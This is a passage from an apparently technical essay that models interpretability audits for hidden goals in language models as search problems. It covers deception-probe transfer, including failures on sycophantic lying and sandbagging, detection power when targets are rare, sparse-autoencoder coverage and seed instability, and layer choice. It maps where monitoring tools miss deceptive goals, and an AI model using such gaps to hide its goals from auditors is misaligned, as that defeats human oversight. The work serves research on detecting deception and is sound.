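Yoo and Skapars reduced the error without retraining on the new data. They split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the role-play data varied most, and searched for a small set on which the role-play probe transferred well. Sets of 8 to 15 components raised the AUC to 0.929 for Report and 0.832 for sandbagging. But they chose these sets using labelled test data. When a language model instead chose the components that seemed to describe deception in general, the AUC was 0.881 for Report and only 0.662 for sandbagging. The experiment covers one model and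 one training dataset, so it is better evidence that a transferable direction can exist than that auditors know how to find one.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues trained separate probes on five kinds of true and false statement (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. On two kinds of lying, however, the probes did little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. In the other, the statements followed an instruction to play a dishonest person, so the user expected falsehoods and a true statement counted as a lie.

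A probe trained on this last dataset had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. In the angle formula, an AUC below 0.5 means an angle above 90°, so the probe points partly backwards and tends to score lies as honest and vice versa. Lateral range has no equivalent, because distance may make a searcher miss a glove but does not make them mistake empty ground for one.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe, so a shared direction existed, but no single dataset was enough to find it. The target direction can also change with further training. In the base version of Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUC of 0.74. In the version Meta trained further as a chat assistant, the AUC fell to 0.62, so an angle measured before that training is out of date.

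Researchers disagree about how far auditors should look for one general probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single universal deception probe raised AUC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which threats they care about and match probes to them. They got the larger gain by choosing probes after seeing the results, but their experiments on synthetic data suggest that auditors could achieve it by choosing in advance if they knew the type of deception. Auditors looking for a hidden goal don't yet know the type, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

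Kumar (2026) is more optimistic in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tracing the fragility of deception probes in Google's Gemma 3 models to narrow training data. Probes trained on text in a wider range of styles reached an average AUC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data, in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. This shows that a broad training set can bring the angle close to zero for one kind of variation. However, the failures on sycophantic lying involve a new kind of deception, which is a larger change than a new style of deceptive text.

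For trained probes, then, angle doesn't meet the requirement that its spread be known. Researchers could estimate the spread by leaving out each known kind of deception in turn, training a probe on the others and recording the angle to the one left out. That would be better than guessing, but the estimate would cover only the kinds of deception that researchers had thought to include.

### When only some inputs carry the signal

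The angle formula assumes that every example labelled as having the property shows it. Often only a fraction of the inputs do. This fraction is the active share α, which Hai and Li call purity. They study social bias and probe for which of two demographic groups a text refers to.

A researcher might label sentences by the sex of the person described, although only a fraction α of them contain a word such as "man" or "woman". Hai and Li assume that the activations of the neutral sentences lie halfway between the two groups, whatever their label. To get the AUC, draw one sentence with each label. With probability α² both contain a gendered word, and their expected scores are s apart. With probability 2α(1 − α) only one of them does, and the gap is s/2. Otherwise neither does, and the probe can only toss a coin. The best possible AUC is therefore

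AUC = α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

| Active share α | AUC, s = 1 | AUC, s = 4 | AUC, very large s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.76 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.503 | 0.508 | 0.510 |

In the bottom rows, signal strength hardly matters. If 1% of the inputs carry the signal, the AUC is 0.51 even when the signal is infinitely strong.

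Hai and Li tested the law on six models: four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, Google's BERT-base and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested each model on four dimensions of bias (gender, race, religion and age), for 24 combinations. For each dimension, they generated 680 sentences that mentioned a group and 680 neutral sentences with the same contexts, then mixed the two sets in known proportions.

When every sentence mentioned a group, the AUC rounded to 1.000 in all 24 combinations, with separations from about 8 to 40. When only 30% of the sentences mentioned one, in samples of 300, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The formula's maximum at that share is about 0.755, and Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to the small number of training examples. They also measured s once for each combination, on the set in which every sentence mentioned a group, and used that value to predict the AUC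 at nine values of α. The median error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048.

The formula agrees closely with the experiments, but it gives nearly the same curve for every separation s above about 6. The experiments therefore confirm the effect of the active share much more firmly than the effect of separation. More natural wording lowered the separations, usually by about half. For gender in Qwen, the separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8, and the measured AUC of 0.984 was close to the formula's 0.977.

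Inputs also do not divide into active and inactive as cleanly as the formula implies. Hai and Li applied a probe trained on gendered sentences to sentences about professions that contained no gendered word. The scores still followed occupational stereotypes, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.87 across the six models. Counting only sentences with a marker word as active would have missed this. A hidden goal might similarly leave faint traces on inputs that do not trigger it, which would help the auditor. But harmless related concepts might leave the same traces and cause false alarms.

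### What an empty result can show

A probe trained on 300 inputs might have an AUC of 0.53. This could mean that the model doesn't represent the property, or that too few inputs showed it. Hai and Li work out when a researcher can tell these apart.

If scores have nothing to do with labels, the AUC measured on n fresh inputs, half with each label, averages 0.5 with a standard deviation σ₀ of about 1/√(3n). For the test to have a good chance of success, the AUC that the law predicts has to exceed 0.5 by enough:

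AUC(α) − 0.5 ≥ (z₁ + z₂)·σ₀

Here z₁ is 1.64 for a 5% false positive rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real signal. With n = 300, σ₀ is 0.033 and the AUC has to reach 0.583. The active share must then be at least about 0.31 if s = 1, or about 0.087 if s = 8. An auditor whose inputs show the property less often than this should report that the test was underpowered, not that the property is absent.

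Hai and Li also offer a shortcut, α ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n), which gives 0.29 for s = 1 and 0.037 for s = 8. The result is close to the exact answer at s = 1 but less than half of it at s = 8. The shortcut assumes weak separation, where AUC grows in proportion to s, but by s = 8 AUC has almost stopped growing. An auditor who relied on an active share of 0.037 would have about a 28% chance of detection instead of the intended 80%. Hai and Li note that the boundary no longer depends on s above a separation of about 6. All 24 combinations in their main experiment exceed that separation, so the exact condition is the one to use.

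These are also limits for the best possible probe. In simulations, the probes that Hai and Li trained needed an active share 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum to have an even chance of detecting the signal. More flexible probes did not help. On the language models, linear probes detected the signal in 69 of 72 settings, small neural networks in 53, and a nonlinear support vector machine in 46.

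The false positive rate also needs checking, because cross-validation can raise it above the nominal level. Hai and Li, like many researchers, reuse their data this way, training on four fifths of the inputs, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating. They repeated this with five random splits. When they ran the procedure on pure noise, treating the five results as independent gave false positives 22% to 37% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. Treating them as a single result still gave 7% to 11%. They brought the rate below 5% by multiplying σ₀ by 1.4, which nearly doubles the number of inputs required.

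An auditor looking for a hidden goal would usually instead compare 150 prompts suspected of triggering it with 150 ordinary prompts on which it is inactive. If the goal is active on a fraction a of the suspected prompts, the AUC is a·Φ(s/√2) + (1 − a)/2. At s = 8, the same test then requires a to be about 17%, which means the goal is active on about 8% of all 300 prompts, close to Hai and Li's figure.

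The required sample grows as the target becomes rarer. With a very strong signal, Hai and Li's condition requires about 21,000 inputs if the target is active on 1% of them and about 2 million if it is active on 0.1%, because the number grows with the inverse square of the active share.

This boundary limits tests that use the AUC, though Hai and Li describe it as a limit on any audit. The AUC weighs every input equally, including the great majority that carry no signal. Suppose an auditor already has a well-aimed probe for a property with s = 8, and 6 of 300 inputs show it, a share of 2%, which is far below the boundary. Each of those 6 scores lies about 4 standard deviations above or below the neutral average. If the auditor raises an alarm when two or more scores are over 3.5 standard deviations from that average, the false positive rate is about 1% and the detection rate about 99%, provided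 the scores are normally distributed far from the average. An auditor looking for a rare, strong signal should therefore examine the extreme scores. This approach fails when a rare signal is weak, because it produces no extreme scores.

Similar dilution can happen inside a single long text when a probe averages over token positions. Suppose a target is active on 10 of 10,000 tokens and raises the score on each by 4 standard deviations. If the noise is independent from token to token, the average over the text rises by only 0.4 of its own standard deviation, which gives an AUC of 0.61. The highest single score would typically be about 5.5, compared with 3.9 in a text of the same length without the target. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes work behind the probes Google DeepMind uses to detect attempted cyber attacks, reports that a new family of probes named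 MultiMax classified long texts more accurately than probes that average over the text, and dilution may be part of the reason.

Hai and Li's mixture arithmetic applies whatever the probe is looking for, including a hidden goal, but the separations they measured very likely depend on the target. They probed for words like "man" and "elderly", which appear in the text itself, in short English sentences built mostly from templates. The models had between 110 million and 7 billion parameters, and five of the six had no more than 1.5 billion. Nobody has shown that a hidden goal in a large current model would have a separation close to 8. Hai and Li could also set the active share themselves, because they knew which sentences contained a marker, whereas an auditor searching for an unknown goal knows neither the active share nor the separation.

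### Targets that never become active

No test on activations can succeed if the target stays inactive on every input that the auditor tries. Detection requires the target to be active at least once and the instrument to flag it when it is. Let f be the chance that the target is active on a randomly chosen prompt, and g the chance that the instrument flags an active input. Over N independent prompts, the probability of detection is

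P = 1 − (1 − f·g)^N

If a goal is active on 1 prompt in 10,000 and the auditor tries 5,000 prompts, the chance that it is active at least once is 39%. This is P for a perfect instrument with g = 1, so improving the probe, sparse autoencoder or other method of reading activations cannot raise it further. If the auditor initially put the probability that the goal exists at 50%, finding nothing would lower it only to 38%. The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance that the goal is active at least once.

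When f·g is small, the formula is approximately 1 − e^(−N·f·g), which is Koopman's law for random search with N·f·g in place of coverage. Adding prompts is therefore much more like adding search effort than rereading the same input is, because each new prompt gives the target another chance to become active. This holds only if the prompts are independent, and five thousand rewordings of one question may be closer to a single prompt.

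Search theorists have studied targets that show themselves only now and then. Brintzenhofe, in *Deriving Effective Sweep Width for Intermittent Signals*, uses the example of an observer on a buoy watching for a submarine, who can see the periscope only if it breaks the surface while within range. Suppose the signals come at random times, λ per hour on average, and the observer notices any signal within a range R. A target that passes in a straight line at speed v and lateral range r spends a time 2√(R² − r²)/v within range, so the lateral range curve is

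p(r) = 1 − exp( −2λ√(R² − r²) / v )

for r up to R. A closer pass helps here because the target stays within range for longer and has more chances to give itself away. In an audit the number of prompts plays the part of that time.

Brintzenhofe also works out a case with two kinds of signal. A rowboat drifts at night down a channel 20 nautical miles wide, past two observers with infrared sensors. The observers can detect its faint stern light from 1.5 nautical miles away. If someone aboard lights a cigarette about once an hour, they can also detect each lighting from 3 nautical miles away. The probability of detection is 0.3 without the smoker and 0.536 with one. A brief signal detectable from far away can therefore add nearly as much to the probability of detection as a steady, fainter one. This gives an auditor reason to look for faint, constant traces of a goal as well as its rare activations,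 and to calculate the two contributions separately.

Wildlife surveyors have the same problem with animals under water. Fuentes, Bell and colleagues (2015), in *Improving in-water estimates of marine turtle abundance by adjusting aerial survey counts*, distinguish availability bias, where animals in the search area can't be detected, from perception bias, where observers miss animals they could have seen. If turtles are visible 20% of the time and observers notice 80% of the visible ones, observers count 16% of all the turtles. Better binoculars would raise only the 80%. Surveyors can measure the 20% separately, for example by fitting some turtles with depth recorders, but an auditor can't track an unknown goal to see how often it becomes active.

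The two biases multiply, and the effect of a badly aimed probe multiplies with them. Suppose an auditor is looking for the goal that is active on 1 prompt in 10,000, with a separation of 4. The auditor tries 5,000 prompts and sets the threshold to allow one false alarm on average. A perfectly aimed probe then flags 68% of active inputs and has a 29% probability of detecting the goal. If the probe is 60° off, it flags only 6% of active inputs, and the probability of detection falls to 3%.

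Choosing better prompts could help more than improving the probe. An auditor who guessed enough about the trigger to write prompts that activated the goal 1 time in 100 would need only 300 of them for a 95% chance of activating it at least once. The number needed depends on how often the goal is active on the auditor's own prompts, which may have little to do with how often the concept occurred in the training data.

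## Sparse autoencoders: concept frequency and dictionary size

A search with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can only find a target that has a feature in the dictionary. The best evidence on which concepts have features links a feature's presence to how often the concept occurs in training text. This frequency is distinct from the active share, which describes the inputs an auditor examines.

### Which concepts get a feature

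Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, some of which were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features.

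To check whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt ending in that concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five features that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what each feature responded to, and a human rater judged whether any of the five explanations identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the feature responded to. The standard was strict enough that an explanation mentioning mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one with "especially" in place of "such as" just passed.

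Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Even so, the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To find out what determines this, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that varied widely in frequency and had one-word names with few other meanings. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead.

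In all four categories, the dictionaries usually had features for common concepts but not for rare ones. The chance that a concept had a feature followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in the logarithm of the concept's frequency. For each dictionary, the curve crossed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive features. In the largest dictionary, that was a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

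A formula with this shape is

p(f) = 1 / (1 + (f₀/f)^k), with f₀ ≈ 1/A

Here f is the concept's frequency, A is the number of alive features, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, a concept ten times as common as the threshold has a feature 91% of the time, and one a tenth as common has a feature 9% of the time.

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion alive features to include a concept that occurs once per billion tokens, over 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must grow in the same proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of features times the amount of data, so it would rise by a factor of about 7,000.

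### Why common concepts come first

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a simple model to explain the order in which concepts get features. Suppose concept i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of inputs. Each occurrence adds 1 to the SAE's training loss if the SAE has no feature for the concept, and a smaller amount λ if it has one. Giving the concept a feature therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the loss is lowest when a dictionary of N features represents the N most common concepts.

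This assumes that all concepts are equally strong. Doubling a concept's strength roughly quadruples the squared error from leaving it out, so a concept twice as strong as another could get a feature first even if the other is up to about four times as common. An auditor who knew a target's frequency but not its strength could misjudge its chance of having a feature.

The model also assumes that one feature is enough for each concept. For a concept laid out in a circle, such as the days of the week, an SAE can keep reducing its error by adding features that each cover a short arc. If the benefit of extra features declines slowly enough, the SAE will use them for a common circular concept instead of for rare concepts. In one simulation, a single concept of this kind took up most of a dictionary with 100 million features, which represented only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues don't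 know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes in which strength also varied, extra features soon stopped reducing the error.

Real dictionaries show some of the predicted order. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of increasing size on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072, and common features were more likely to persist. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary has a feature for every concept whose frequency sufficiently exceeds the combined frequency of all the concepts too rare to fit. Under Zipf's law, where the nth most common concept is 1/n as common as the first, that combined frequency is so high that the theorem guarantees almost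 nothing. In simulations, however, dictionaries recovered far more concepts than the theorem guarantees.

Researchers can test recovery directly on artificial data, where they know every concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 features. When the concepts' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent.

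The experiment also shows that frequency isn't enough to predict detection. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 concepts equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that sets the number of active features for a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered only 3. The dictionary size and concept frequencies were identical, so a curve measured with one design may be badly wrong for another. This result undermines the assumption in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) that an SAE with 4,096 features learns roughly the 4,096 most common of 16,384 artificial concepts.

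Better training may help sparse autoencoders learn rarer concepts. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a method that achieved an average F1 score of 0.95 on the rarest quarter of 16,384 artificial concepts. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. But the dictionary had as many features as concepts, and a large language model probably has many more concepts than any dictionary has features.

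### Testing frequency as a distance

Detection falls steadily as concepts become rarer, so frequency meets the first requirement for a substitute for distance. But frequency is a property of the target alone. The product f·A is more like a distance because it compares the target's frequency with the threshold of a particular dictionary. The three curves for Claude also coincided when plotted against f·A. An auditor can raise f·A without knowing where the target is by training a larger dictionary, although the cost quickly becomes prohibitive.

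To turn the curve into a probability of detection, the auditor also needs to know how concept frequencies are distributed. Zipf's law is the natural candidate. Templeton and colleagues suggest that it may be related to the threshold they found, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built from artificial data, uses this kind of distribution by default because concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws.

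Suppose there are a billion concepts, every token mentions exactly one of them, and their frequencies follow Zipf's law. The concept of rank r then has frequency 1/(r·H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000,000,000, or about 21.3. Suppose also that the dictionary has a feature for every concept mentioned at least once per 12 million tokens, and for no others. The rarest concept with a feature has rank 12,000,000/21.3, or about 563,000, so the dictionary covers 0.06% of the concepts. But these concepts account for 13.8/21.3, or 65%, of all mentions, because the same sum up to 1/563,000 is about 13.8.

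| Alive features | Share of mentions with a feature | Share of concepts with a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 53% | 0.005% |
| 2.7 million | 58% | 0.013% |
| 12 million | 65% | 0.06% |
| 1 billion | 86% | 4.7% |

The first three rows are for the Claude dictionaries. From the first row to the third, the share of mentions grows by less than a quarter, while the share of concepts grows more than tenfold.

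The two columns are based on different assumptions about the target. If a concept's chance of being the target is proportional to how often it is mentioned, a perfect reading of the largest real dictionary has a 65% chance of finding the target, and finding nothing lowers an initial 50% estimate that the target is present to 26%. If every concept is equally likely to be the target, the chance is 0.06% and the estimate stays at 50%. Under Zipf's law, each order of magnitude of frequency contains about the same number of mentions, so weighting concepts by mentions is close to assuming that the logarithm of the target's frequency is uniformly distributed. An auditor might assume this about an unknown target, but nobody has evidence that hidden goals fit either column's assumption.

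The share of concepts is also more sensitive to unmeasured details than the share of mentions. Replacing the sharp threshold with the sigmoid for k = 1 leaves the share of mentions at 65% but raises the share of concepts to about 0.4%, because there are so many rare concepts that even a small chance of detecting each one adds up. If every token carried about 21 concepts instead of one, the original threshold would fall at rank 12 million, and the dictionary would cover 79% of mentions and 1.2% of concepts.

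With one concept per token, the example also has far more alive features (12 million) than concepts above the threshold (563,000). Most of the features would have to represent something else, such as narrower versions of concepts that already have a feature.

### Splitting, absorption and missing information

Templeton and colleagues found many such narrower versions. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, a pattern called feature splitting. The larger dictionaries also contained earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, so some of the added features represented new concepts.

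Splitting becomes a problem for an auditor when a specific feature activates in place of a general one, which researchers call absorption. A dictionary may have one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". If the "lion" feature also encodes the first letter, the general feature may not activate on that word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) compares SAE features with linear probes for the first letters of words and finds that none of the SAEs tested matches the probes. An auditor who monitored a general deception feature could likewise miss a kind of deception that had its own feature.

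*A is for Absorption* also introduced a standard way to measure absorption and splitting, which *Tree SAE* (2026) describes. Researchers use a probe to find the direction for a letter, then select the SAE features that best predict it. They count a case as absorption when those features fail to detect the letter, and as splitting when adding another feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The method requires a known concept with labelled examples, so it can't measure absorption for an unknown target.

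Absorption may also depend on how researchers set up the SAE. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that the feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered in still larger dictionaries. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries to use more features at once.

The completeness figures may understate coverage, because a concept without its own feature may still be represented. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that information is not necessarily absent when a general feature fails to activate. The 60% figure for London boroughs is therefore not an estimate of the share of boroughs Claude represents.

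But an auditor can look for New York City in a combination of features only after thinking of New York City, and a probe may then work better. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) discuss a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did not outperform classifiers built directly on the activations. They argue that SAEs are most valuable for discovering concepts researchers could not have specified beforehand. For discovery, it matters a great deal whether the target has its own feature. The objection limits what a missing feature can show about the model, but a target the auditor hasn't thought of is no easier to find by browsing.

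### From chemical elements to hidden goals

The completeness study covered elements, cities, animals and foods, all with one-word names. The threshold was roughly the same in all four categories, which is some reason to expect it to apply to other concepts. But a goal such as "gain the user's trust in order to mislead them later" has no single name to search for, so its frequency is hard to define. An auditor could count texts that describe the goal, texts written by someone pursuing it, or inputs on which the model pursues it, and these counts could differ by orders of magnitude.

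A goal might also have no feature of its own because the model represents it through common concepts, such as trust, persuasion and concealment. The auditor could find a feature for each of these concepts and dismiss it as ordinary. The auditor would then fail to recognize the goal even though the SAE's features captured it.

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a text mixture very similar to Claude's training data, so concepts that were rare in one dataset were also rare in the other. They therefore could not tell whether rare concepts lacked features because the model represented them poorly or because the SAE had been trained on too few examples.

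Later work varied the SAE's training data while keeping the model fixed, and shows that this data matters. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs for the same embedding models on different collections of text. Any two dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their feature directions, and features that occurred often in both collections were more likely to match. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) makes use of this effect by training SAEs on text selected for a particular subject. These SAEs captured more of the rare concepts in that subject than SAEs trained on general text.

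This gives the auditor a way to change the effective distance that takes less compute. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens in general text might occur once per million in a well-chosen collection, well above the threshold of a dictionary with 12 million alive features. The auditor has to guess the target's subject but not the target itself. The method can't help if the model represents the concept only weakly, or if the selected texts mention the goal without activating it.

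### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE's features also depend on the random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one dictionary with its closest available counterpart in another trained with a different seed. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 both between the directions used to read the activations and between those used to rebuild them. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

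Some of the unshared features had clear explanations, so a dictionary may by chance lack a concept that an auditor could have recognised. Features that activated most often tended to appear with every seed, and the rarest tended to appear with only one. However, many unshared features activated more often than features that all the dictionaries shared.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) measured this relationship on Pythia-160M in *Position*, a paper urging researchers to make SAE features more consistent. They trained TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, from different seeds and compared the directions of matched features.

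| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The overall average cosine similarity was 0.80, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that consistent dictionaries are achievable. This contradicts Paulo and Belrose less sharply than it seems to, because many pairs could still fall below 0.7, and because Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries and found that overlap declines as dictionaries grow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

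These comparisons include only features that at least one SAE has learned. They omit concepts that every dictionary missed, just as Richardson's reports of vessels sighted from aircraft omit vessels that weren't sighted. The similarity figures therefore measure how reproducible the learned features are, and can't replace a detection rate for concepts chosen in advance.

Reading several dictionaries may improve an auditor's coverage, but their coverage does not simply add, because some features appear in every dictionary and others in hardly any. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others, which makes over 100,000 features found only once. Capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to estimate a population from two catches, would have given an estimate of only about 78,000 features in total from the first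 two dictionaries, because it assumes every feature is equally easy to find.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured this unevenness with 96 SAEs trained on OpenAI's GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. Unstable features activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

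Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across seeds, but together they occupied much the same set of directions each time. This suggests that each SAE divides the same region of activation space differently, so a target in that region would leave some trace in every dictionary but have no single feature that reappears across them. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many of them as stable ones to allow for their lower frequency. This is only weak reassurance for an audit, because a rarely active goal hardly changes an average over all inputs.

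### Matching features to annotated concepts

The completeness study relied on written explanations and one human judgement per concept. A more direct approach is to start with examples that people have already labelled and test which features activate on them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) did this for SAEs trained on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2.

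The method allows a concept to have several features. It picks the feature that best matches the labelled images, sets aside the images that feature covers, and looks for another feature to match the rest. It stops when adding a feature no longer improves the F1 score. This finds concepts split among several features, which a search for one dedicated feature would miss.

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also created pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on and off with the attribute. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. The experiments used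 images, but they give reason not to assume that a larger dictionary is better in every respect.

Studies of language models need such controls just as clearly. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while keeping each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These SAEs averaged 0.87 on an automated test of whether features had good explanations, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A well-explained feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a concept the model uses. To get a false positive rate for the completeness figures, researchers would have to repeat the completeness test on an SAE constrained in this way and count how often raters still found a dedicated feature.

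## Layer, component and token position

Concept frequency doesn't account for where in the network the auditor looks. The most literal substitute for passing distance is the number of layers between where the model computes a target and where the auditor reads. If the model computes the target at layer 20 and the auditor reads layer 25, the distance is five layers.

### A curve with one side

The residual stream after layer ℓ is the sum of everything written to it so far:

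h_ℓ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_ℓ

Here h₀ represents the token itself and uᵢ is what layer i adds. Suppose layer m writes the target by adding a vector that moves active inputs a distance a away from inactive ones. Before layer m, the sum does not contain the target, so no method can detect it there. From layer m on, the vector stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it by adding its opposite, though the additions of later layers can also make it too hard to detect.

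To see how drowning out would work, suppose that activations vary with variance 1 along the target's direction at layer m, and that each later layer adds independent variation with variance τ². The separation is then

s = a / √(1 + (ℓ − m)τ²) for ℓ ≥ m, and 0 for ℓ < m

The table uses a = 4 and τ² = 0.1, with a probe that points straight at the target.

| Layer the auditor reads | Separation | AUC | Detection at a 1% false positive rate |
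|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer before m | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| m | 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| m + 10 | 2.8 | 0.98 | 69% |
| m + 30 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |

A lateral range curve falls off on both sides of the track, but this curve drops abruptly to zero on one side and declines slowly on the other. An auditor who reads one layer too early finds nothing, while one who reads 30 layers too late still finds over a third of the active inputs. The area under this curve also can't serve as a sweep width, because it would mainly reflect how early the model computes the target. In a 60-layer model, an auditor could read a target computed at layer 5 from more than 50 layers, but a target computed at layer 55 from only a few.

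Real signals may fade more slowly than this, because a trained probe can cancel noise that also appears in other directions. The model may also build up the concept over several layers, in which case there is no single layer m.

### What layer scans found

Hai and Li trained their social bias probes at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, which have 12 layers each. When every sentence mentioned a demographic group, the AUC was close to 1 at every layer. These targets are words in the input, so the residual stream contains them from the start and the AUC does not change sharply between layers.

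The layers differed when only some of the sentences mentioned a group. The last layer was not the best in any of the eight combinations of model and bias dimension, and reading the best layer instead raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.060. In five of the eight, the best layer was 1 or 2, which fits a signal that starts in the words and slowly fades through the later layers.

The cliff should appear for concepts that take more computation. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning at each layer of two small language models. The reasoning probe separated questions that require several linked facts from questions that require one. Each probe had 5,000 examples with the property and 5,000 without it.

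Palit and colleagues located a concept by looking for the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply. They chose this over the most accurate layer because a concept may be readable in a later layer only because that layer retains what earlier layers wrote.

| Concept | Gemma-2-2B: layer | Accuracy there | Llama-3.2-1B: layer | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 88.2% | 1 | 55.2% |
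| Reasoning | 15 | 87.6% | 9 | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 80.1% | 15 | 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22 | 90.0% | 14 | 90.9% |

The order of the concepts is similar in both models, but the layers differ. The truthfulness result for Llama-3.2-1B is too close to chance to locate anything.

A concept's position can be ambiguous even in Gemma-2-2B. Probes could read toxicity from early layers, and two features in the very first layer, which respond to slurs and insults, already predicted much of the toxicity score. Yet the steepest rise came at layer 22. An auditor reading layer 10 could be 10 layers past the target or 12 layers short of it, depending on how they define its position. The average reasoning score also departed from the simple curve, falling below its starting value between layers 6 and 14 and then recovering at layer 15.

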